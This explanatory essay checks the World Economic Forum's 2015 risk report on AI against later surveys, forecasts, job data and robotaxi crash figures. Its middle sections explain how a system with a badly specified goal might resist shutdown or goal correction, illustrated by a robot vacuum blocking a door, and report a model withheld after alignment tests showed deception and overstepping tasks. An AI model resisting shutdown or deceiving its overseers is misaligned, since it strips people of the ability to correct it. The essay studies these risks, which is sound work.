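# The World Economic Forum's Global Risks 2015 report and what it expected of artificial intelligence

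## The report, its survey and its chapter on emerging technologies

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, best known for the meeting of political and business leaders it holds each January in Davos. Since 2006 it has published a yearly report on global risks, by which it means uncertain events or conditions that could seriously harm several countries or industries within ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) was the tenth in the series. Most of its pages concern war, water, public debt and the growth of cities. One six-page chapter covers emerging technologies and includes a single-page box on artificial intelligence (AI).

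The box appeared in January 2015, years before most people had used a chatbot, and presented some fairly definite expectations about AI to an audience of ministers and chief executives. The Forum's ten-year horizon ended in January 2025, but the box also covered "the next few decades" and the second half of the century. By December 2026 there was some kind of evidence on everything in it.

### Who made the report, and for whom

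The Forum's partners on the report were Marsh & McLennan Companies, an American group of insurance brokers and consultants, and Zurich Insurance Group. Each had a seat on the three-person steering board. The National University of Singapore, the Oxford Martin School and the risk centre of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania were academic advisers.

The World Economic Forum also set up an advisory board that year to comment on method and content. Its eighteen members came largely from government, finance and international bodies. They included the economist Nouriel Roubini and Ursula von der Leyen, then German defence minister and now president of the European Commission. Another member was Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His colleague there, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had just published a book on machines far cleverer than people, and the report's box on AI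 cites it.

Organisations that the Forum asked about the series commonly said they used it to build scenarios, prepare crisis exercises and train senior decision-makers. *International conflict tops list global risks 2015* (2015), the launch release from the Wharton business school, calls the report a compass and "not a crystal ball". That description fits the survey, which records opinion, better than it fits the AI box, which contains statements about the future that can turn out true or false.

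### The survey, and AI's place in it

The ranking of risks that makes headlines every January comes from the Global Risks Perception Survey. For the 2015 edition, the World Economic Forum sent the survey to leaders and experts in its own network between mid-July and the end of September 2014. It received 1,120 replies and kept the 896 that were at least half complete. Of these respondents, 41.5% worked in business, 18% in universities and 8% in government. Nearly three-quarters were men. Economics was the most common field of expertise, at 41.3%, while technology accounted for 16.2%, or roughly 143 people.

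Respondents answered two questions about each of 28 risks. The first was "How likely is this risk to occur globally within the next 10 years?" The second asked how great the worldwide impact would be if it did. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7 or chose "don't know". The Forum scored each risk by averaging the answers of people who had rated both its likelihood and its impact, with no extra weight for expertise.

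The survey included AI only as one of four examples in an entry called "massive and widespread misuse of technologies", beside 3D printing, synthetic biology and geo-engineering (deliberate interference with the climate). Respondents had to rate all four together, even if they feared AI greatly and 3D printing not at all. The word "misuse" was also a problem, because it suggests a terrorist with a home-made virus or a criminal with a printed gun. The main danger described in the report's box on AI is a machine that pursues goals its makers have specified badly. That involves no misuse, so a careful respondent might have left it out.

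The entry was not in the top ten for either likelihood or impact. The Forum's chart of the 28 risks plots it as a point without giving its scores; the averages across all the risks were 4.82 for likelihood and 4.74 for impact. Among the other technological risks, data theft ranked ninth and cyber attacks tenth for likelihood, and a breakdown of critical information networks was in the top ten for impact. Respondents also linked technological risks closely to man-made environmental catastrophes, which suggests that many were thinking of spills and contamination rather than artificial intelligence.

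The World Economic Forum itself gave a reason to be cautious about such a low placing. It asked whether the results were partly due to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Respondents had just lived through the seizure of Crimea, the rise of Islamic State and an Ebola epidemic, and they ranked war between states first for likelihood and the spread of infectious disease second for impact. To examine the effect, the Forum asked people which five risks worried them most over 18 months and over ten years. War, state collapse and terrorism worried them more over 18 months, while water, food and the failure to adapt to climate change worried them more over ten years.

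Later rankings of infectious disease support this suspicion. A table in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) shows that it dropped out of the top five for impact in the 2016 edition and was still missing in 2017. Covid-19 arrived in 2020, well within the ten years that respondents were supposed to consider. The memory of Ebola had faded after 2015, but the danger had not shrunk. AI had caused no comparable disaster by 2014, and a risk without one is at a disadvantage in such a survey, whatever its real size.

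### AI in the later surveys

Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) recorded in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* that by 2017 the Forum had renamed the shared entry that covered AI "adverse consequences of technological advances". The new name could include accidents, unlike the old one, but it did not make AI prominent. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2016), cyberattack was the highest-ranked technological risk, at 11th for both likelihood and impact, so any entry that covered AI ranked lower.

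Survey respondents first assessed AI separately in the 2017 edition, when the World Economic Forum added a special set of questions on emerging technologies. Almost 750 people completed that year's survey. *Understanding the technology risks landscape*, a chapter of the same edition, charts the benefits and harms that respondents expected from twelve technologies. Biotechnologies, and AI together with robotics, stood out as most in need of better governance. The 2017 edition also has a full chapter on AI, up from a one-page box in 2015. It covers the transfer of decisions from people to programs and the dispute over whether to prepare for machines with greater general intelligence than ours.

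By 2022, a broad entry on "adverse tech advances" had reached eighth place in the ten-year ranking, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). In its latest survey, the Forum asked more than 1,300 people about 33 risks, with a separate entry for AI, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest climb of any risk between the two horizons. The Forum attributes the climb to respondents either thinking the harm is still distant or counting it as part of nearer dangers such as armed conflict and misinformation.

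When respondents chose a single top risk for 2026, 4% chose AI, which placed it eighth. It ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. AI probably ranked higher for 2026 than for the next two years because the single-choice question counts only each respondent's top concern, so about fifty people can put AI in the top ten, while a severity score averages all respondents, including the many who expect little to happen before 2028.

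In the 2026 list, the World Economic Forum asks about "frontier technologies" separately from AI. They rank last, at 33rd, over two years and 25th over ten, 20 places below AI. The old entry combined the two, which hid the difference between them.

The Forum's rankings do not strictly show that AI rose from outside the top ten to fifth in eleven years. A risk cannot rank 30th on a list of 28, and its rank can change merely because the Forum has split or merged other risks. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) counts around 20 risks that disappeared or were merged into others between the 2013 and 2017 lists. The measures also changed. In 2015 likelihood and impact each had a seven-point scale, by 2017 the impact scale had five points, and the 2026 ranking uses severity. The respondents changed too, and only 43% of those in 2014 had also answered the year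 before. The Forum warned about comparisons across years in both the 2015 and 2017 editions. The rankings support a looser claim, that respondents in 2026 treated AI as one of the gravest dangers of the coming decade, while the 2014 questionnaire gave respondents no way to say so even if they thought it.

The World Economic Forum argued that perceptions were worth surveying because many of these risks lack the data for anything better, and because what leaders believe affects what they decide. That is sensible, but it makes the survey evidence of what powerful people pay attention to. Judging the risks themselves calls for asking other people, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views in between. Of its 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years.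 Specialists have their own bias, since people who think AI is harmless seldom spend years studying its dangers.

### The chapter's argument

The survey shows little about what respondents thought of AI in particular, so this account relies on chapter 2.4, "Engineering the Future". In that chapter, the World Economic Forum divided the risks of new technology into the foreseen and the unforeseen. The foreseen risks include modified crops escaping from a trial, a laboratory storing a lethal virus carelessly (as had happened in the United States in 2014), thieves selling a dangerous technology, and hackers attacking a medical implant.

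The Forum said that unforeseen risks come above all from what it called new fundamental capabilities, and gave synthetic biology and AI as its two examples. It reasoned that a technique that opens up a range of new actions will have uses and effects its inventors did not think of. Laboratory tests cannot reveal all of these, because some arise only once many people use the technique outside the laboratory. By then it may be too late to withdraw it, and some of the effects could be existential, meaning that they could endanger the future of human life.

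The Forum suggested that foresight alone would not settle what to do. It asked whether anyone would have stopped the large-scale burning of fossil fuels had they known that it would lift many people out of poverty and also change the climate. It asked the same about the Haber-Bosch process, used to make artificial fertiliser, which greatly increased food production but harmed biodiversity. It then named several things that make both kinds of risk worse: the exponential growth of computing power, which might lead to a tipping point; the speed at which ideas travel between connected people; and the complexity of the new techniques, which regulators struggle to understand. The rest of the chapter discusses rules and the difficulty of writing them when nobody knows how a technology will develop.

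The division between foreseen and unforeseen risks is not entirely clean, because a risk is no longer unforeseen once somebody has described it in print. The dangers in the AI box are therefore foreseen, at least in outline. The general claim that surprises will come cannot be refuted, because any surprise confirms it and after a quiet decade one could still come. The argument is a good reason to watch new technologies closely, but it is empty as a forecast until somebody adds particulars, which the box was meant to supply for AI.

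The Forum gave three technologies a box each. Sandberg wrote the one on synthetic biology, the design and building of organisms from made-to-order DNA. Marie-Valentine Florin of the International Risk Governance Council, who also sat on the advisory board, wrote about gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than they would by chance. Bernhard Petermeier, of the Forum's staff, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the box on AI. The Forum's team had also interviewed Russell on 12 November 2014.

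The box refers to Russell in the third person, as co-author of the world's leading AI textbook, and cites him for the view that the core problem is to align a machine's goals with human ones. The report discloses his part in writing the page only in the acknowledgements, 23 pages later. This does not make the view wrong, but the best-known passage on AI in the report is one expert's judgement rather than a finding of the Forum's survey, which included no such question.

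Petermeier and Russell began with existing AI systems, including IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Apple's Siri, and a Google car that had driven itself for hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads. They considered this substantial progress, but wrote that a machine that could stand in for any human worker was still an elusive dream. They quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark from the 1980s that it is easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

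### How people received it, and what the box expected

In the launch text, the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 global risks 2015* (2015), John Drzik of Marsh calls for safeguards and governance to prevent "avoidable disasters" from new technology. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge called the report lucid and was glad it reinforced the message of two CSER advisers, Bostrom and Russell. Russell had co-written the page in question, so this praise was not independent. Andrew Maynard (2015), in *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies*, welcomed the "critical spotlight" but pointed out that people working on nanotechnology and similar fields had wrestled with these governance problems for well over a decade. He thought the existing effort was far from sufficient. Neither CSER nor Maynard discussed whether the expectations about AI were likely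 to come true.

Those expectations, in the order of the box, were these:

- **Human-level AI:** it comes in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and much smarter AI follows within years or decades.
- **Misdirected goals:** if AI smarter than people has goals slightly different from those its makers intended, it may be impossible to stop.
- **Jobs:** within a few decades AI replaces human labour, partly or fully, in many occupations, and the resulting unemployment may be permanent.
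- **Vehicles:** self-driving cars have to weigh injury to passengers against injury to pedestrians, and the law needs an answer for those who think the car chose wrongly.
- **Weapons:** several nations work towards weapons that choose targets and fire without human intervention, and it is unclear who answers for a breach of international law.
- **Trading:** programs make millions of economically significant decisions before a human can notice and react, which brings new risks to finance and other fields.

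## When human-level AI would come and whether its goals would match ours

### The survey behind the date

Petermeier and Russell said the AI box's date for human-level AI, the second half of the century "if not sooner", came from "the most-cited living AI scientists". Their source was a poll by Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, who published a short version in 2014. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results.

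In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. For one group, they took the hundred most-cited authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine and replaced those who had died with living authors. Twenty-nine of this group replied, and they are the "most-cited living AI scientists" the box refers to.

The two philosophers asked about "high-level machine intelligence" because they thought the phrase "human-level" would put some experts off. They meant a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and name the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The medians for the 29 were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

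The typical respondent thought human-level AI was about as likely to come before 2050, the midpoint of the century, as after it. The box's wording therefore makes these scientists sound a little more cautious than they were, even though it ends with "if not sooner". The mean year for even odds, 2072, fits the wording better, but the form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very distant answers can raise a mean.

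The box errs in the other direction on the next step, to much smarter AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of reaching the first milestone. The 29 gave medians of 5% and 50%. A 50% chance over thirty years falls short of expecting it to happen. The full set of 170 respondents gave a higher figure for thirty years, 75%, but the box does not cite them.

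The 29 may also not be representative. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who belonged to another of the groups, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 17 of the most-cited scientists who had not replied, and two responded. Both expected human-level AI earlier than the median, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. The published averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 of the 170 did for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom wanted to gauge opinion and did not offer the results as well-founded predictions.

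### What forecasters expect now

The best-known later surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. It asked about a harder milestone, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median researcher in the 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching this by 2060, and in the 2023 survey by 2047.

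Researchers' forecasts probably moved by more than the three years between 2050 and 2047, because the later date was for a harder milestone. The 2050 date was for a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, and the 2047 date was for one that beats every worker at every task. Any machine that meets the second standard also meets the first, but the reverse is not true, so researchers whose views had not changed over the decade should have given the second a later date. The surveys don't show how much more the forecasts moved, because they asked different people.

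The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a decade of AI progress does. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation fairly soon afterward.

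The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a standing panel in spring 2026. Its experts estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, supposing that this happens before 2100. Their median was 2050, the same year as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The panel's definition of AGI was stricter than the poll's in requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but looser in leaving out physical work. The condition about 2100 also makes the median earlier, because it excludes futures in which AGI takes longer.

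Some individual forecasters now give much earlier dates. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. Two days later, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They brought their dates forward after METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

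| Forecast | What has to exist | Even odds by | Compared with 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited scientists, 2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2050 | – |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 10 years later |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 3 years earlier |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 | 66 years later |
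| Expert panel, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at a high professional level | 2050 | No change |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| Legg, 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65%) | Over 20 years earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 | 23 years earlier |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from differences in the second column. Erdil's ten years reflect a real difference, because full automation is at least as demanding as Müller and Bostrom's milestone. The 23 years of Lifland and colleagues are not comparable in the same way, because a machine could outperform every AI researcher and still be unable to repair a roof. But they are relevant to the second half of the box's forecast, because if AI takes over AI research, the step from human-level to smarter-than-human AI could be short, as Müller and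 Bostrom had already pointed out.

Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, since it can arrive only once. Forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave 81% odds that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, some fourteen years before the deadline, though one event cannot refute odds of 30%.

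### Easy tests and hard perception

The box qualified its date for human-level AI with Moravec's remark that tests are easy for computers but a one-year-old's skills are "difficult or impossible". Progress since 2015 has mostly followed that pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A computer checked the proof, which very few professors could have found.

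AI models still have trouble with simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Moravec predicted this weakness, but it has become small, since there were few wrong answers. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 73% depends partly on the questions they started with.

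Moravec's remark also covered mobility, which an exam on a screen does not test. Self-driving cars test it in a limited way, and they now carry passengers in several cities, so his "difficult" has held up better than his "impossible". His observation also helps explain why forecasts differ so much. The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out of its definition, while AI Impacts included it. Anyone who expects AI to master physical work later than intellectual work should give the two questions very different dates.

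### How a slightly wrong goal could do harm

Petermeier and Russell worried about badly specified goals and dismissed the film plot in which a machine wakes up and turns malicious. They drew this worry from a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom's book. Russell had set out his own version on the website Edge two days after the Forum interviewed him.

The argument starts from a plain notion of intelligence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. Economists express such a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The system multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

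EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* an outcome, *P* its probability and *U* its utility. Omohundro expects capable systems to approach this pattern because departing from it wastes resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning petrol without ending up better off.

The function may leave out something people care about. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes a system optimising a goal that depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the goal does not penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible, as when King Midas wished for gold without excluding his food.

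*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) takes a household example from Russell's textbook. An engineer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its container, so it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt out and collects it again.

As an invented example, suppose the robot scores one point per gram of dirt and collects ten grams a minute from a floor that holds 100 grams. If it cleans the floor once and stops, it scores 100. If it keeps emptying itself back onto the floor and cleaning again, it scores 600 in an hour, assuming that emptying takes no time. If the owner switches it off after twenty minutes, it finishes with 200. If it can instead spend one minute blocking the door, it loses ten points but collects for the other 39 minutes and finishes with 590. Staying on is therefore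 worth 390 points, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. A second power supply would be worth something too, and the scoring function subtracts nothing for the electricity the owner pays for.

A real vacuum cleaner does none of this, because it has no model of owners or switches. The argument applies only to systems that can model such things, which is why it concerns advanced AI. Omohundro's *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) extends it to several subgoals that help with almost any goal: self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources, and protecting the utility function from change. The last would make a mistake in the system's goal hard to correct, because the system can foresee that it will achieve less of its present goal if its makers rewrite that goal.

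The box also argues that once a system is much more capable than people, it is not clear that they could stop it from using all available resources, any more than chimpanzees can stop humans. The comparison shows that a more capable side can get its way without any ill will. It is a weaker guide to what people could do in advance, because chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, choosing their goals or testing them, as people could with an AI system.

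Even people who worry about this pattern disagree about how general it is. Omohundro applied it to almost every sufficiently powerful system. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were more careful and asked for research into when gathering resources is really the best strategy. A system might have much less reason to gather them if its goal had a limited scope or heavily discounted the distant future. They also thought it might be possible to design systems that do not resist shutdown, which researchers call corrigible. The vacuum cleaner would behave far better if it scored points for a clean floor, but it would still have a reason to keep people off the floor.

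### The critics of 2014 and 2015

Russell's Edge essay was a reply to *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people were worrying about algorithms when they should worry about the devices that do the harm. Lanier imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it hardly matters whether terrorists or an algorithm direct the drones, because society has to control them either way. He added that no algorithm at the time was good enough to run such a scheme.

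That advice is sound for drones but works less well against a system that finds its own means, because nobody can list the dangerous devices when the danger lies in what the system chooses to use. Lanier's remark about the algorithms is also dated. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The harmful device can therefore be an ordinary computer that is already connected.

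Russell met other critics on 30 June 2015, at a panel in Washington held by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Its president, Robert Atkinson, supported money for safety, according to InsideSources. He objected mainly to the apocalyptic tone, which he thought was pushing policy in the wrong direction when the country should be doubling or tripling AI research. Russell answered that AI would be a threat only if people made it one, and that far too little work was going into preventing that.

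Atkinson feared that calling AI dangerous would dry up funding or provoke a backlash that halted progress (ITIF, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, 2015). Neither has happened so far. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees complain of nearly the opposite, an intense competitive pressure that keeps any company from slowing down alone. Atkinson's objection concerns the effects of saying that AI is dangerous, so even if it were entirely right, it would not refute the argument about goals.

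CIO's *The Terminator question* reports that Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University expected people to build trust in AI by using it, as they had with earlier advances in computing. Engineers usually make things safe this way, and it works as long as they can try again after a mistake. Russell replied that a system may avoid being switched off if it looks further ahead than you do, takes in more information and does not have exactly your goals. If so, the method fails in the case that matters. Veloso also wanted more research into building protections into future systems.

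Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted people to judge AI by the problems they use it for, and thought it was premature to worry about safety before there was basic research to worry about. The panellists guessed that superhuman intelligence would arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years, which may partly explain why some felt more urgency than others. No report of the event describes a panellist denying that a capable machine with a wrong goal would be a problem.

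### What the evidence reaches

By 2026 the first part of the argument was no longer only hypothetical, because one of the best-funded laboratories in the world had tried to build a system that did what it was told and had not succeeded. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

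The episode supports the claim that goals go wrong even when skilled people are trying to get them right. The result could still be stopped, since OpenAI noticed the fault, withheld the model and released another in November. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", though Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

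Other researchers seem divided. Half of those who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave odds of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because the questions seemed to assume the danger. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI, few named a threat to human existence. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts extinction at 5% may well worry more about something likelier. Concern has not faded since. In a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving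 systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Polls cannot settle whether people could stop a smarter-than-human system, and an experiment would require such a system. Tests on weaker models help only up to a point. If Omohundro is right, a sufficiently capable system treats any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve, so a barrier's success against a weaker system is poor evidence that it would hold against a much stronger one.

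## What deployed systems have shown about jobs, cars and trading

### Why this automation might be different

The AI box's nearer-term expectations concern systems that companies already use, so payroll and crash records offer a partial test of them. The first expectation is about jobs. People have feared automation since at least the power loom, and the usual reply is that machines also create work. The loom ruined hand weavers, but cheaper cloth sold in larger quantities, and the mills needed people to tend and repair the machines. On this view, the danger is in the transition, because displaced workers may be slow to learn the new trades.

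Petermeier and Russell shared that worry and doubted that workers could retrain fast enough to keep employment high. They also worried that AI might be better than people at the new jobs it creates, which would leave displaced workers with no jobs to move into and might make unemployment permanent.

AI that does every job better than people would not by itself cause permanent unemployment. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. People could likewise keep jobs that AI does better, as long as AI was scarce. For permanent unemployment, AI would also have to be so cheap and plentiful that people could compete with it only by accepting a wage too low to live on. That is close to the milestone AI Impacts asks researchers about, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Permanent unemployment is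 therefore more a possible result of the box's first forecast than a separate forecast, and it should arrive no sooner.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The box's source on jobs was a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Brynjolfsson has since helped produce some of the most widely discussed data on AI and jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees at any time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

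They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the others. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has since widened. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

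The decline comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Anthropic's model Claude in different occupations. Employment of young people fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in those where users mostly work on tasks with it. This is their best evidence that AI has something to do with the decline, since a general slump in hiring should not differ between the two kinds of occupation.

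The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Without controls, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero in their data. The graduate adjustment is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure.

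Timing is another difficulty, because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points this out and covers two papers that date the fall in hiring to those eight months. It also reports that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, the rise should be larger among the most exposed workers.

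### The Danish evidence

Payroll studies of this kind infer AI's effect from what it could do in each occupation. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked workers whether they used AI. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Their late-2024 survey reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024, then compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after chatbots arrived.

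The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The effect was also close to zero for people who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them a lot of time.

They found that early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in those that did not. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the decline should have appeared first at the firms using them.

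This evidence is not conclusive, for two reasons. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents that work through long tasks on their own became common and while the American gap was still widening. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because of what it expects AI to do next year, whether or not it uses a chatbot today. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem for all comparisons between firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't. AI probably explains some of young workers' difficulties since 2024 and rather little of what happened before.

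Humlum and Vestergaard also found that where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 8% where employers did not. These tasks included checking AI output and fitting the tools into the firm's routines. So far, people are doing the new work, as they did after earlier inventions. But a better machine might take over the checking, so the finding describes only 2024 and doesn't refute Petermeier and Russell.

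### Call centres, and what is not yet due

Call-centre work is the clearest case of an occupation that is shrinking worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

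One experiment suggests how AI could reduce the need for workers without replacing any single worker. SIEPR describes a large call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices. If the number of calls stayed the same, the centre could handle them with about 13% fewer people.

The doubt about retraining expressed in the box looks justified for call-centre workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

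The Philippines is a partial exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. The two reports are compatible because the Philippine figure includes much work besides answering calls, and because an industry can grow in one country while shrinking globally.

Partial replacement has probably begun in some occupations, which is less than the "many occupations" in the box. But Petermeier and Russell gave "the next few decades", which means 2035 at the earliest, and nobody can call unemployment permanent until it has lasted through several recoveries. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a shorter-term prediction, made in 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one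 to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

### Driverless cars

The Google car in the box drove its test miles with a person on board who could take over. The project later became Waymo, a sister company of Google. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and by November they were giving over half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

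Waymo calculates that over this distance its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's absolute figure, 841 fewer crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 185.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's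 rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. An average over several cities is therefore a poor guide to how the cars will do in a new one.

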